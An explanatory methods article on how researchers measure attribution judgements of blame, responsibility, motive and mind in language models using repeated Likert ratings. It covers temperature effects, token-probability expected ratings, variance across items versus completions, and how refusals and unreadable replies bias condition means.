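# Measuring attribution judgements in language models with repeated Likert ratings: variance, sample sizes and effect sizes

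## What an attribution rating is and how a language model gives one

An attribution judgement assigns a cause, a motive, responsibility, blame or a mental capacity to a person, an animal, a thing or an AI system. People make such judgements when they decide who started a quarrel or why a colleague resigned. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, now make them too when users ask them to weigh disputes or screen applications, and when social scientists use them in place of human participants. To study how a model makes these judgements, researchers usually ask it for a number on a scale. They ask the same question many times, change one detail, such as the ending of a story, ask the new version many times, and compare the average answers.

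A question about mind can be a single sentence. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked three models "To what extent does a cheetah experience emotions?" and had them answer on a scale from 0 ("Not at All") to 10 ("Very Much"). Questions about motive need a story. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) described a physician, Dr Bauer, who learns that a colleague has billed a health insurer for services that nobody provided. They then asked for agreement, from 1 to 6, with statements such as "Dr Bauer wanted to help others". An item is one such question or statement in a fixed wording.

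*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) provides an example of causal judgement, with human judges instead of models. Participants read about a human and an AI system, one of which instructs the other to hack bank accounts. They judged how far each had caused the outcome and, separately, how much blame each deserved. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) give an example of blame in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. During an artillery exercise, a general orders a strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The platoon leader knows that workers are cleaning inside one of them, but the general does not. The platoon leader picks that building, and the strike injures the workers. The question is how much blame the general deserves: none, low, medium or high. In the theory that Yu and colleagues draw on, having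 a causal part in an event is necessary but not sufficient for responsibility. Responsibility is in turn necessary but not sufficient for blame, because there may be a justification or excuse.

In literary scholarship and computing, "attribution" also means working out who wrote a text, which is a question with a true answer. Researchers cannot look up whether a whistleblower acted partly from spite, or how much a cheetah feels, so studies of attribution judgements compare a model's ratings with human ratings, or with the same model's ratings in another condition. Social psychologists use the word both for inferring a lasting trait from behaviour and for explaining the behaviour, as *Attributions as behavior explanations* sets out. Ratings of motive and cause are explanations, but ratings of a cheetah's emotions fit neither use well.

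### An ordered scale with unknown distances

A Likert rating is a single answer on an ordered, numbered scale with labelled ends. The format goes back to the social psychologist Rensis Likert. Strictly, a Likert scale is a set of several items whose answers a researcher combines, but people also use the name for the format of a single answer.

The points on the scale are ordered, but the distances between them may not be equal. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) point out that "completely disagree" and "moderately disagree" may be close together in a respondent's mind, with "moderately agree" much further away. *Interpretation of response categories in patient-reported rating scales* tested one common set of labels on people with Parkinson's disease and others of the same age, and found that "A good bit of the time" did not lie midway between "Some of the time" and "Most of the time".

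A mean treats the distances between adjacent ratings as equal, even if they are not. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, reviewed the articles that mentioned Likert in three psychology journals, and every one that analysed ordered ratings made this assumption. They showed that it can produce effects where none exist, hide real ones and reverse the order of two groups, and that averaging over several items does not fix this. Other methodologists defend treating the distances as equal.

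Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, think this dispute misses the more basic question of whether one number can stand for a whole distribution. In their invented data, 100 Marines and 100 college students say how often they feel sad, from "never" to "always". Scoring the answers from 1 to 5 gives the students a higher mean than the Marines (3.62 against 2.75), yet 30% of the Marines answer "always", compared with 20% of the students. A simple check follows from their argument, which is to compare the share of answers at or below each point of the scale. If that share is never smaller in one condition than in the other, no respacing of the points that keeps their order can reverse the gap between the means. Here the Marines' share is larger at some points and smaller at others, so which group has the higher mean depends on the spacing.

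For language models, assuming that the scale points are equally spaced does limited harm as long as claims are only about the ratings themselves. If a model rates cows higher than cars on average, that is a fact about its output whether or not the spacing is equal. Equal spacing becomes necessary when someone claims that a two-point gap near the bottom of the scale is as large a difference in attributed mind as a two-point gap in the middle.

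### From the prompt to a number

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) uses a fairly typical prompt in a follow-up to the Dr Bauer study. The prompt describes an imaginary respondent, tells the story, sets out the six-point scale, requires a single number, gives the statement and ends with "Answer:". At that position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A token is a word, a piece of a word or, in this case, a digit.

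Normally the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. One answer sampled this way for one prompt is called a completion. A script then extracts the number from the completion. Wu and Shi did this with four of Anthropic's Claude models, using one completion per prompt. They counted a reply without a digit from 1 to 6 as missing, which happened twice in tens of thousands of requests.

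With Gemma 4 12B, a Google model whose weights are public, they sampled nothing. They took the probabilities of the digits 1 to 6 and divided each by the sum of all six. That sum deserves a look of its own. If a model puts most of its probability on the opening of a refusal, the little that remains on the digits is a poor guide to anything, and Wu and Shi dropped every rating for which the sum fell below 0.20. (A scale that runs to 10 brings a further nuisance. In models that split numbers into single digits, the token "1" can be a rating of 1 or the start of a 10.)

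The probabilities with which a model gives each point of the scale, for one item under fixed settings, form its rating distribution. Write p(k) for the probability of rating k. The mean μ and the standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the ratings spread around the mean, are

μ = Σ k · p(k)

σ = √( Σ (k − μ)² · p(k) )

*Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) gives a worked example using metaphor ratings instead of attribution ratings. For the metaphor "Evolution is a lottery", the older OpenAI model GPT-3.5 Turbo assigned a probability of 0.768 to a rating of 2, 0.195 to 3 and 0.037 to 1. These probabilities give a mean rating of 2.158 and a standard deviation of 0.46.

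Some providers do not reveal these probabilities. For their models, *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) estimates the distribution from ten completions. This estimate is coarse, because a rating with a true probability of 5% will be absent from about six in ten samples of that size.

### Temperature

Temperature is the setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. Inside the model every token has a score, its logit z, and the probability of rating k is proportional to exp(z_k). At temperature T the software first divides every logit by T. Since exp(z_k/T) equals exp(z_k) raised to the power 1/T, the new distribution follows from the old one:

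p_T(k) = p(k)^(1/T) / Σ_j p(j)^(1/T)

or, for short, p_T(k) ∝ p(k)^(1/T). At T = 1 the model's own probabilities stand, at T = 2 their square roots (rescaled to add up to one) replace them and the distribution flattens, and at T = 0, which the formula reaches only as a limit, the most probable rating comes up every time. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, applied the formula to a moral questionnaire with ratings from 0 to 5. They compared its predictions with 50 actual completions of each prompt at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and the two agreed well.

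For the lottery metaphor the formula gives these values, leaving aside ratings other than the three most probable:

| Temperature | Rating 1 | Rating 2 | Rating 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.037 | 0.768 | 0.195 | 2.16 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.580 | 0.292 | 2.17 | 0.63 |

The mean hardly changes between T = 1 and T = 2, because the ratings on both sides of 2 gain probability. At T = 0 the ratings have no spread and no longer show the model's lean towards 3.

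This is why Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier answers. In Miller's example, a model takes a true-or-false test, and its chance of answering correctly at T = 1 is spread evenly across questions between 1/3 and 1. Its expected score is 2/3 at T = 1 but 3/4 at T = 0, so lowering the temperature changes the quantity being estimated. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) warns that commercial models run on a provider's servers may give different answers even at T = 0.

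The formula assumes that the rating is a single token drawn from the full distribution. Many services also apply nucleus sampling, or top-p, which draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95 and T = 1, the lottery metaphor would never be rated 1, because ratings 2 and 3 already have a total probability of 0.963.

A bigger departure comes when the model writes out its reasoning before the number, as Claude Opus 5.5 could do in Wu and Shi's study because they had no way to switch its thinking off. Each token depends on the tokens before it, a point that *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing models by repeated queries, makes the basis of its statistics. The reasoning may therefore settle the rating well before the digit appears. The rating distribution is then an average over every piece of reasoning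 r that the model might write:

P_T(k) = Σ_r P_T(r) · p_T(k | r)

Temperature acts on both factors. There are far too many possible texts to compute the sum, so researchers have to sample completions and count.

### How far the ratings spread, and how well anyone knows their mean

Suppose a model gives an item these ten ratings on a scale from 0 to 10: 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7. Their mean is 5.0. The squared distances from the mean add up to 12. Dividing by 9, one less than the number of ratings, and taking the square root gives an estimated standard deviation of 1.15. (Dividing by 10 would make the estimate slightly too small, because ratings lie closer to their own mean than to the true one.)

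The standard error estimates how much the mean would vary if the researcher repeatedly drew ten new completions. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of completions, here 1.15/√10, or 0.37. With 1,000 completions, the standard error would fall to 0.04, but the standard deviation would still be about 1.15 because it describes the spread of the model's rating distribution.

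Studies of attribution mostly concern a mean gap, the difference between the mean ratings of two conditions. If the ratings in both conditions are as spread out as in the example, the standard error of the gap is √(0.37² + 0.37²), or 0.52, with ten completions per condition, and 0.05 with a thousand. A gap of 0.2 points is therefore indistinguishable from zero with ten completions per condition, but almost four standard errors from zero with a thousand.

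Completions are cheap, so a researcher can make almost any gap statistically clear in this way. Token probabilities do it at a stroke, because they give the mean that an endless run of completions would approach. Neither method touches the uncertainty that comes from the choice of items. For a mean over n items with K completions of each, and items drawn at random from some larger stock, Miller splits the variance, which is the square of the standard error, like this:

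variance of the mean = (variance between items + average variance within an item / K) / n

Collecting more completions per item (raising K) reduces only the within-item part of an estimate's variance, while adding items (raising n) reduces the between-item part as well. Wu and Dreher make the related point that, when simulating survey respondents, drawing more answers from one model samples the same system repeatedly without adding new respondents.

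Whether a researcher must repeat completions, items, wordings or models before a mean gap supports a claim depends on what the claim is about. A thousand completions of the cheetah question in each condition are enough for a claim about how one model answers one sentence. A claim about how that model attributes mental capacities to animals needs other animals, and capacities other than emotion. If the claim is about the question's meaning rather than its wording, the gap has to persist when the question is reworded. A claim about language models in general needs several models, preferably from several developers. Across the 15 models that Costa and colleagues tested, the model family accounted for 96% of the variation in how steady the ratings were, measured on a logarithmic scale. A second model from the same developer therefore adds little, at least on that measure.

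## Credit, responsibility and blame: how the question is put

When a student fails an exam, a researcher can ask a model which of several causes explains the failure, how much blame the student deserves, or how strongly it agrees that the student was responsible. These questions produce different kinds of numbers, and the difference between two conditions can depend on the form of the question as well as on the conditions.

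### Causes that compete for one answer

Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, examined whether three language models explain success and failure differently for people of different genders, races, religions and nationalities. In a typical prompt, the sentence "Wei, a Chinese, won a national math competition" is followed by four possible explanations: high effort, high ability, an easy task or good luck. After a failure, the options are low effort, low ability, a difficult task or bad luck. The design is based on attribution theory in social psychology, which classes effort and ability as internal causes, and task difficulty and luck as external ones.

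The score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the four options:

d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck)

If a model gives effort 0.45, ability 0.25, difficulty 0.20 and luck 0.10, then d is 0.70 − 0.30, or 0.40. A positive score means the model gives more weight to internal causes than to external ones.

To compute their attribution gap, Raj and colleagues add a second person with the same outcome to the prompt and calculate the first person's score again:

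Δd = d_single − d_paired

If Wei's score rises from 0.40 alone to 0.55 beside another winner, Δd is −0.15. A negative gap therefore means more personal credit in company after a success, and more personal fault after a failure. The second person's probabilities do not enter the calculation. (An appendix also uses "attribution gap" for a comparison between the two people in one prompt, where a positive value means that the first person gets the more internal explanation.)

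The formula for these scores uses probabilities, but according to the appendix, the scores were calculated from log probabilities. This limits what the scores can show, because the two methods can give scores with opposite signs. If the probabilities are 0.60 for effort, 0.02 for ability, and 0.19 each for difficulty and luck, adding the first two and subtracting the others gives 0.24, which is internal. Doing the same with their natural logarithms gives −1.10, which is external, because the logarithm of 0.02 is far below zero.

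Raj and colleagues also tested whether each group's scores differ from zero when people appear alone. For the model Aya-Expanse-8B and nationality, 478 of 600 tests were significant at the usual 5% level, and 372 remained so after the stricter of two corrections for running many tests. But a score above zero only shows that the model favours internal causes for that group, and it may favour them just as strongly for every other group. To show bias, a test has to compare two groups' scores directly.

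This study repeats each prompt with five names per group. Its scores use token probabilities, so it did not need to repeat completions. Using several names supports a claim about groups better than five completions for a single name would.

In this format, the four options share one total, so a model that gives more credit to effort must give less to another cause, and it cannot answer that a victory took both great talent and great luck. It also cannot give a cause outside the list, as in Raj and colleagues' example of Mary, who won no award in a competition because she never entered it. Separate ratings for each cause would remove the shared total but require four answers per event.

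### Levels of responsibility and blame

In the artillery story from the previous section, Yu and colleagues ask about one person at a time, and the model answers "no", "low", "medium" or "high". They compared the answers of 32 models with the labels of two experts in social psychology. The experts agreed on 7,639 of the 8,800 questions (86.8%), and these became the benchmark. Keeping only these questions gives each one a reference answer but removes the cases that people find hardest to judge.

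On average, the 32 models matched the experts on 43.10% of responsibility questions and 39.82% of blame questions. Many of the models are small, and the best, Grok-4.3, reached 58.00% across both. Yu and colleagues also checked whether the models ranked the people in each story in the same order as the experts did. This agreement was higher for blame, with an average rank correlation of 0.400, than for responsibility, with 0.348 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

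A model can get every label wrong and still put people in the right order, for example if the experts label three people "no", "low" and "medium" and the model labels them "low", "medium" and "high". One possible reason for such shifts is that the experts had a written definition of each level, such as "high" for someone who is a central source of the harm, whereas the models saw only the four words. A constant shift has little effect on a comparison between conditions, because it cancels when the researcher subtracts one mean from the other, at least until the ratings reach the end of the scale.

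Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, used a finer scale and had human means for comparison. In their main story, Patient A and Patient B both need a kidney and are alike except that Patient B smokes, drinks heavily, abuses drugs or eats badly. Patient A gets the kidney because of Patient B's habit. The model judges whether Patient B is responsible for the habit, for the organ failure and for not being selected. It answers on a scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", scored from 1 to 5. Each of the four habits appears in two versions, one in which Patient B stopped after the diagnosis and one in which Patient B continued.

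| Patient B's responsibility for | Models | Humans | p-value | Effect of stopping, models | Effect of stopping, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the habit | 4.43 | 4.42 | 0.809 | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| the organ failure | 3.76 | 3.94 | below 0.001 | −0.46 | −0.33 |
| not being selected | 3.37 | 3.56 | below 0.001 | −0.89 | −0.79 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if models and humans did not really differ. It comes from Welch's t-test, which divides the gap by its standard error and allows the two groups to have different spreads. Hosseini and colleagues chose this test because the earlier human study reported only means, standard deviations and sample sizes.

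The model means come from twelve models. Seven ran both with and without a reasoning mode, which makes 19 configurations. Each went through ten sessions at temperature 1, so with eight versions of the story there are 1,520 ratings per question. These ratings are far from independent, because the median configuration gave its most common answer in 84% of trials about the habit and 68% of trials about not being selected. Hosseini and colleagues therefore base their tests on averages per configuration or per condition instead of single answers.

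The model means are lower because of the configurations without reasoning, which averaged 3.66 on organ failure and 3.23 on not being selected. The configurations with reasoning averaged 3.91 and 3.55, close to the human figures.

The close match between models and humans on the habit (4.43 and 4.42) depends on the format. In each session, the model rated all eight versions in one conversation. When Hosseini and colleagues put every question in a separate prompt, without the earlier questions and answers, the model mean for the habit fell by 0.39, to about 4.0. That drop is twice the size of the gaps between models and humans that had p-values below 0.001. The single conversation is the fairer comparison with the human participants, because they also answered one question after another, but 4.43 doesn't represent how the models rate this habit in general.

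The word in the question may matter too. In another set of stories, models and humans rated on a 7-point scale whether not getting the kidney was Patient B's "own fault". The models averaged 2.90 and the humans 4.84. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models which readily assign responsibility resist assigning fault. But the stories changed along with the word, which weakens the evidence for this. In all the new stories Patient B had stopped, and in a third of them Patient B had no way of knowing the risk. When Patient B did know the risk, the models' mean was 3.82, still below the midpoint of 4, so some reluctance to assign fault probably remains. A clean test would replace "responsible" with "at fault" and change nothing else.

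Researchers also cannot tell from a rating how the model would act on it. When models were asked who should get the kidney in the same stories, they chose to decide randomly in 82.6% of trials, while 67.6% of the humans gave it to Patient A.

### What each format gains and loses

The simplest way to get a graded judgement is to ask for only a number. Such replies use few tokens and are easy to read with a script. The rating is also at a known position, so its token probabilities are available. But the model has no room to work through a complicated story, and a bare number doesn't show when the model has misread the question.

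Letting the model reason first can bring its answers closer to human ones. Across Yu and colleagues' models and both kinds of question, agreement with the experts rose from 40.45% with direct answers to 43.13% with step-by-step reasoning. In the seven models in which Hosseini and colleagues could turn reasoning on or off, turning it on raised ratings of responsibility for the organ failure by 0.36 points and for not being selected by 0.56. Kim and colleagues also collected their ratings of mind with and without reasoning. A study that lets the model reason in only one condition will therefore confound the effect of reasoning with the effect it is meant to measure.

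Reasoning has a less obvious effect on the spread. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models score the quality of texts from 1 to 9 and read the probabilities of the nine digits. For one test set, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's rating distribution averaged about 0.8 points without reasoning and 0.3 points after it. They let the model write only one piece of reasoning per text, however, always taking the most probable next token. The full spread has two parts:

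variance of the ratings = average variance after a given piece of reasoning + variance between the mean ratings that different pieces of reasoning lead to

The digit probabilities after a single piece of reasoning don't capture the second term, the variance between pieces of reasoning. If half of a model's possible reasoning always leads to a rating of 3 and the other half always leads to a 7, the probabilities after any one piece show no spread, but ratings from repeatedly sampled whole replies would have a standard deviation of 2.

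Many studies collect several ratings in one structured reply, usually as JSON text that pairs each question with its answer. The Dr Bauer study gathered 28 ratings this way. The model processes the story only once, and the procedure resembles a human questionnaire. But every rating after the first depends on the ratings already in the reply, so 28 answers from one reply carry less information than 28 separate ones. Varying the order of the items at least keeps the same earlier rating from always influencing the same later one. A single formatting error can also lose all the ratings in a reply.

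Verbal categories such as "low" and "high" avoid the ambiguity of an unlabelled 3, but they are coarse, and the researcher still has to convert them to numbers to compute a mean. Yu and colleagues also ran their open models at temperature 0, with one answer per question and prompt, so their data cannot show a shift of less than one category on a single question.

A researcher can also let the model answer freely and classify the text afterwards. This comes closest to what an ordinary user sees, but the classifier adds its own errors. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* describes a check in which GPT-4.1 sorted free answers into five categories and two people rated 100 of the same answers. In four cases, GPT-4.1 was two or more points away from one of the human raters. Errors at that rate could produce a small gap between conditions if they were more common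 in one condition, but otherwise they matter little.

*QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to language models, can also have the model assign a percentage to each point on the scale. A single reply then gives a whole distribution, but these percentages may not match how often the model would actually give each rating.

### The expected rating from token probabilities

The expected rating is the mean of the rating distribution, computed from token probabilities instead of completions. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) rescales the probabilities of the rating tokens as Wu and Shi did, and *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) uses token probabilities as weights in an average of the ratings. Together the two steps give

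expected rating = Σ k · q(k) / Σ q(k)

where q(k) is the probability of the token for rating k before rescaling.

Suppose a model rates blame from 1 to 5 in two conditions, and the ratings 1 and 5 have negligible probability:

| | q(2) | q(3) | q(4) | Sum | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 3.20 |
| Condition B | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 3.35 |

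For condition A the calculation is (2 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.54 + 4 × 0.27) / 0.90 = 3.20. The gap between the two condition means is 0.15 points. At temperature 0 the model would answer 3 in both conditions, so the measured gap would be zero. With ten completions per condition, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.26, too large to detect a 0.15-point difference.

Wang and colleagues compared how well the expected rating and the single most probable rating predict which of two texts people prefer. The expected rating was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, partly because it produced fewer ties. On one test set, Llama-3.1-8B's most probable rating was the same for both texts in 35% of pairs, although its full distributions often differed.

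The method works only if each answer has a token that no other answer shares. The kidney scale would not work, because "definitely no" and "definitely yes" begin with the same word. Many providers also return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, so some ratings may be missing from the list. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) deals with this by restricting the model's vocabulary to the permitted answers.

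A harder problem arises when the model would not have started its reply with a number. If it tends to write "My answer is 4", the digit probabilities at the opening position describe a reply that it rarely gives. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with written answers to multiple-choice questions and found that they often gave different options, especially on sensitive topics where models tend to refuse. In *Look at the Text* (2024), even the model with the fewest mismatches had them in 10% of cases. These models date from early 2024, and the figures may not apply to current ones, but a researcher can easily repeat the check by sampling some full replies and comparing their mean with the expected rating. If the two differ, the researcher can begin the reply with "My answer is" and read the digit probabilities that follow.

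### Refusals and unreadable replies

Some replies contain no usable rating, because the model declines to blame anyone, gives a range or ignores the format. The script that reads the replies determines which ratings count as usable. Yu and colleagues' script looks for the last valid label inside a box that the prompt requests. If there is none, it takes the last free-standing "no", "low", "medium" or "high" anywhere in the text. A reply that has no box and ends with "there is no excuse for this" would therefore count as a judgement of no blame.

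Most researchers drop unusable replies and average the rest. This can produce a difference between conditions even when the underlying judgements are the same. Suppose that in both conditions a model is disposed to rate blame at 4 in 60 of 100 completions and at 2 in the other 40, for a mean of 3.20. In one condition the story names a real politician, and the model refuses in half of the cases where it would have answered 4. That leaves 30 fours and 40 twos, with a mean of 2.86. The conditions now differ by 0.34 points, and sampling a thousand completions would make this difference look more certain without removing it.

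Asking again until the model gives a number does not help, because it collects the same selection of replies as discarding the refusals. Restricting the vocabulary to digits produces them in the same proportions as among the unrestricted replies that begin with a digit, and also leaves no record of the refusals.

A study should therefore report the share of valid replies separately for each condition, because an overall figure can hide differences between them. For token probabilities, the equivalent measure is the sum over the rating tokens, which was 0.90 in condition A and 0.80 in condition B in the example above. In Yu and colleagues' data, 98.49% of all replies were valid, but when Llama-3.1-8B reasoned step by step, only 87.83% of its replies about responsibility were valid, compared with 97.96% of those about blame. When it answered directly, both figures were 100%.

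These shares also show how much the missing replies could matter. If a share v of the replies is valid and their mean is m, then filling in the missing ones with the lowest or the highest rating gives the two extremes that the full mean could take:

lowest possible mean = v · m + (1 − v) · lowest rating

highest possible mean = v · m + (1 − v) · highest rating

In the example with the politician, v is 0.70 and m is 2.86. On a scale from 1 to 5, the full mean therefore lies between 2.3 and 3.5. The other condition's mean of 3.20 falls inside that range, so the apparent gap is no evidence of a difference in blame. For Llama-3.1-8B, with the four levels scored from 0 to 3, the range is 0.37 points wide for responsibility and 0.06 points wide for blame. A gap of 0.2 points between the two could come entirely from replies that the script could not read.

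## Ratings of ability at temperatures from 0 to 2: what temperature changes

Raising the temperature made almost no difference in a study of how people and a language model judge ability, even though a higher temperature flattens the model's rating distribution and so should spread out repeated ratings.

For *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) wrote 60 sentences about people doing things that take some skill, 30 with "even" ("Even Mike can bake a cake") and 30 with "only" ("Only Mike can bake a cake"). The first example implies that Mike is probably a poor baker, and the second that he is better than everyone else.

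In the study, 108 people rated the ability of the person in each sentence on a five-point scale. Each participant saw one of four layouts, in which the scale ran either across or up the page and the low-ability label was at either the usual or the opposite end. The prompts for the model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, reproduced the four layouts and asked for a single whole number from 1 to 5. Brousse and Radpour ran every prompt 20 times at a temperature of 1, which gave 60 × 4 × 20 = 4,800 ratings.

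| | Mean for "even" | Mean for "only" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.07 | 4.31 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.41 | 5.00 | 3.59 |

The gap had the same direction in all four layouts. But all 2,400 of the model's ratings for "only" sentences were 5, so their mean was exactly 5.00. The model's ratings for "even" sentences also varied much less than the human ones.

In a follow-up with some of the sentences, Brousse and Radpour varied the temperature from 0.0 to 2.0 and drew 20 completions per item, condition and temperature. The ratings stayed highly stable across this range for both label orders.

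Twenty identical ratings of one sentence are weak evidence that the model would always give that rating. If it had a 10% chance of giving some other rating, 20 completions would still all agree about one time in eight. The 2,400 ratings together are much stronger evidence, and they put the average probability of a rating other than 5 below about one in 800, with 95% confidence.

### Why a near-certain answer stays put

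The temperature formula has a simple consequence for the odds between any two ratings a and b:

p_T(a) / p_T(b) = (p(a) / p(b))^(1/T)

At T = 2, the odds of one rating over another are the square root of the odds at T = 1. If a 5 is 999 times as likely as a 4 at T = 1, it is still about 32 times as likely at T = 2. The table applies this to a model that gives only two ratings, 4 and 5.

| Probability of a 5 at T = 1 | Probability of a 5 at T = 2 | Chance that 20 completions at T = 2 are all 5 |
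|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.750 | 0.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.909 | 15% |
| 0.999 | 0.969 | 54% |
| 0.9999 | 0.990 | 82% |

A model that assigns 90% probability to one rating at T = 1 would show clear variation at T = 2, while one that assigns it 99.9% would often show none in 20 completions. Brousse and Radpour similarly explain their flat results by noting that temperature can only add randomness to the model's existing distribution.

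The table leaves out tokens that are not ratings, which can make up a large share of replies at high temperatures. If a vocabulary had 100,000 such tokens, each with a probability of one in a billion at T = 1, one of them would come up about once in 10,000 draws. At T = 2, each probability is replaced by its square root before normalisation. The square roots for these tokens add up to about 3.2, against about 1 for the near-certain rating, so roughly three quarters of the replies would not be ratings. Llama's unlikely tokens must have been far less likely than this, or something such as a top-p limit kept them out of the data. A study that uses temperatures above 1 should therefore report the share of valid replies for each temperature as well as for each condition.

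Like Wu and Dreher, Brousse and Radpour warn against treating repeated runs of one model as different people. The standard deviation across completions therefore measures something different from the standard deviation across people, even when the two values match.

### How temperature changes a gap between conditions

When a model is less certain, temperature changes both its ratings and the gap between two conditions. Suppose that in condition A a model gives a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and that in condition B these probabilities are reversed. The table shows the gap and Cohen's d (the gap divided by the standard deviation of the ratings) at four temperatures. The last column gives the number of completions per condition needed for the gap to be twice its standard error.

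| Temperature | Mean, A | Mean, B | Gap | Standard deviation | Cohen's d | Completions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.45 | 4.55 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 194 |
| 1 | 4.40 | 4.60 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 4.31 | 4.69 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 12 |
| 0 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0 | undefined | – |

The gap is ten times as large at T = 0 as at T = 2, although every row uses the same model and the same two questions. Most of the change in Cohen's d comes from the change in the gap, because the standard deviation hardly changes until the temperature is quite low. At T = 0 the standard deviation is zero, so Cohen's d is undefined. If one study at T = 0.5 and another at T = 1 report different values of Cohen's d, the difference may be due more to temperature than to the effects being studied.

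Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the number of completions needed from 48 to 12 (last column), but it also changes the gap being measured. Reporting the full-point gap at T = 0 would badly overstate how differently the model responds to the two conditions.

A low temperature can also hide a gap between conditions. Suppose that at T = 1 condition A now gives a 4 with probability 0.9 and a 5 with probability 0.1, while condition B gives a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4. The means are 4.1 and 4.4, a gap of 0.3. At T = 0 the model answers 4 every time in both conditions, so the gap is zero. As the temperature falls from 2, the gap first grows from 0.20 to a maximum of 0.32 near T = 0.7, then shrinks to 0.16 by T = 0.25.

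If the model uses only two ratings, no temperature above zero can reverse the direction of the gap between two conditions' mean ratings, but with three or more ratings a change in temperature can. For example, if at T = 1 the model answers 4 with probability 0.4, 2 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.3 in condition A, and almost always answers 3 in condition B, then A's mean is 2.5, which is lower than B's. At T = 0, the model always answers 4 in condition A, so A's mean is a full point higher than B's.

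Changes in ratings with temperature can be hard to see in an average over many items. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested whether models rate a statement as truer after seeing it repeatedly. Each model played a social media user and scrolled through five feeds that all contained the same statement. It then rated the truth of that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. Bouleimen and colleagues ran three open models on 100 statements at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0. They estimated how much repetition would shift the rating of a statement that the model would otherwise rate at the midpoint. For each model, the estimates at the two temperatures differed by at most 0.047 points.

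One possible reason is that the models were nearly certain of most ratings. Another is that the changes cancelled out. At T = 0.1, the gap may have grown towards a full point for some statements and vanished for others, as in the two examples above. Either way, the result is reassuring for an average over 100 items, but a study with a single scenario can't rely on it.

### When the model reasons first

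All these calculations assume that the model gives its rating straight away. If it reasons first, temperature also affects the reasoning, and the formula no longer predicts the ratings.

Suppose a model can begin its reasoning about Mike in three ways. With probability 0.4 it starts with Mike's skill and gives a 5. With probability 0.3 it starts with luck, and with probability 0.3 it starts with how easy the recipe is, and both of these lead to a 2. At T = 1 the model gives a 2 in 60% of its completions and a 5 in the other 40%, for a mean of 3.2. At T = 0 it would take the most probable opening, the one about skill, and give a 5 every time. Applying the formula to the shares at T = 1 would instead predict a 2 every time, which is three points too low on a five-point scale.

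### Choosing a temperature to match human ratings

Some researchers adjust the temperature until a model's ratings vary as much as people's do. *Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models* (2025) tests this with ratings of cognitive appraisal, the way a person interprets an event. Several of the rated statements concern attribution, such as whether the writer's own behaviour, another person or chance caused the event. The main dataset has 1,200 short descriptions of events, each with five human ratings for each of 21 statements, from 1 ("Not at all") to 5 ("Extremely"). The model is prompted to take the writer's perspective, and the experiment is repeated at temperatures from 0 in steps of 0.25, up to 1.5 for the larger models.

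The Wasserstein distance measures how similar the model's ratings are to the human ratings. It is the average number of scale points by which ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so lower values are better. On a scale with one-point steps, it equals the sum, over all points, of the absolute difference between the human and model shares of ratings at or below that point.

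| Model | Distance at T = 0 | Lowest distance | Temperature of the lowest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.130 | 1.094 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.144 | 1.078 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.070 | 1.012 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.092 | 0.945 | 1.5 |

No single temperature is best for all four models. For the two large models, the best temperature is the highest one tested, so a higher one might have done better. The improvements over T = 0 are modest, between 3% and 13%, and even the smallest distance is almost a full point on a five-point scale.

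In this study too, temperature did little to spread the ratings of Llama 3.3 70B, the model that Brousse and Radpour used. The study also measured the difference between the variance of the model's ratings and that of the human ratings. A baseline that always gives the same rating, and so has no variance, had an average error of 0.883. Llama's error was 0.882 at T = 0 and still 0.820 at T = 1.5.

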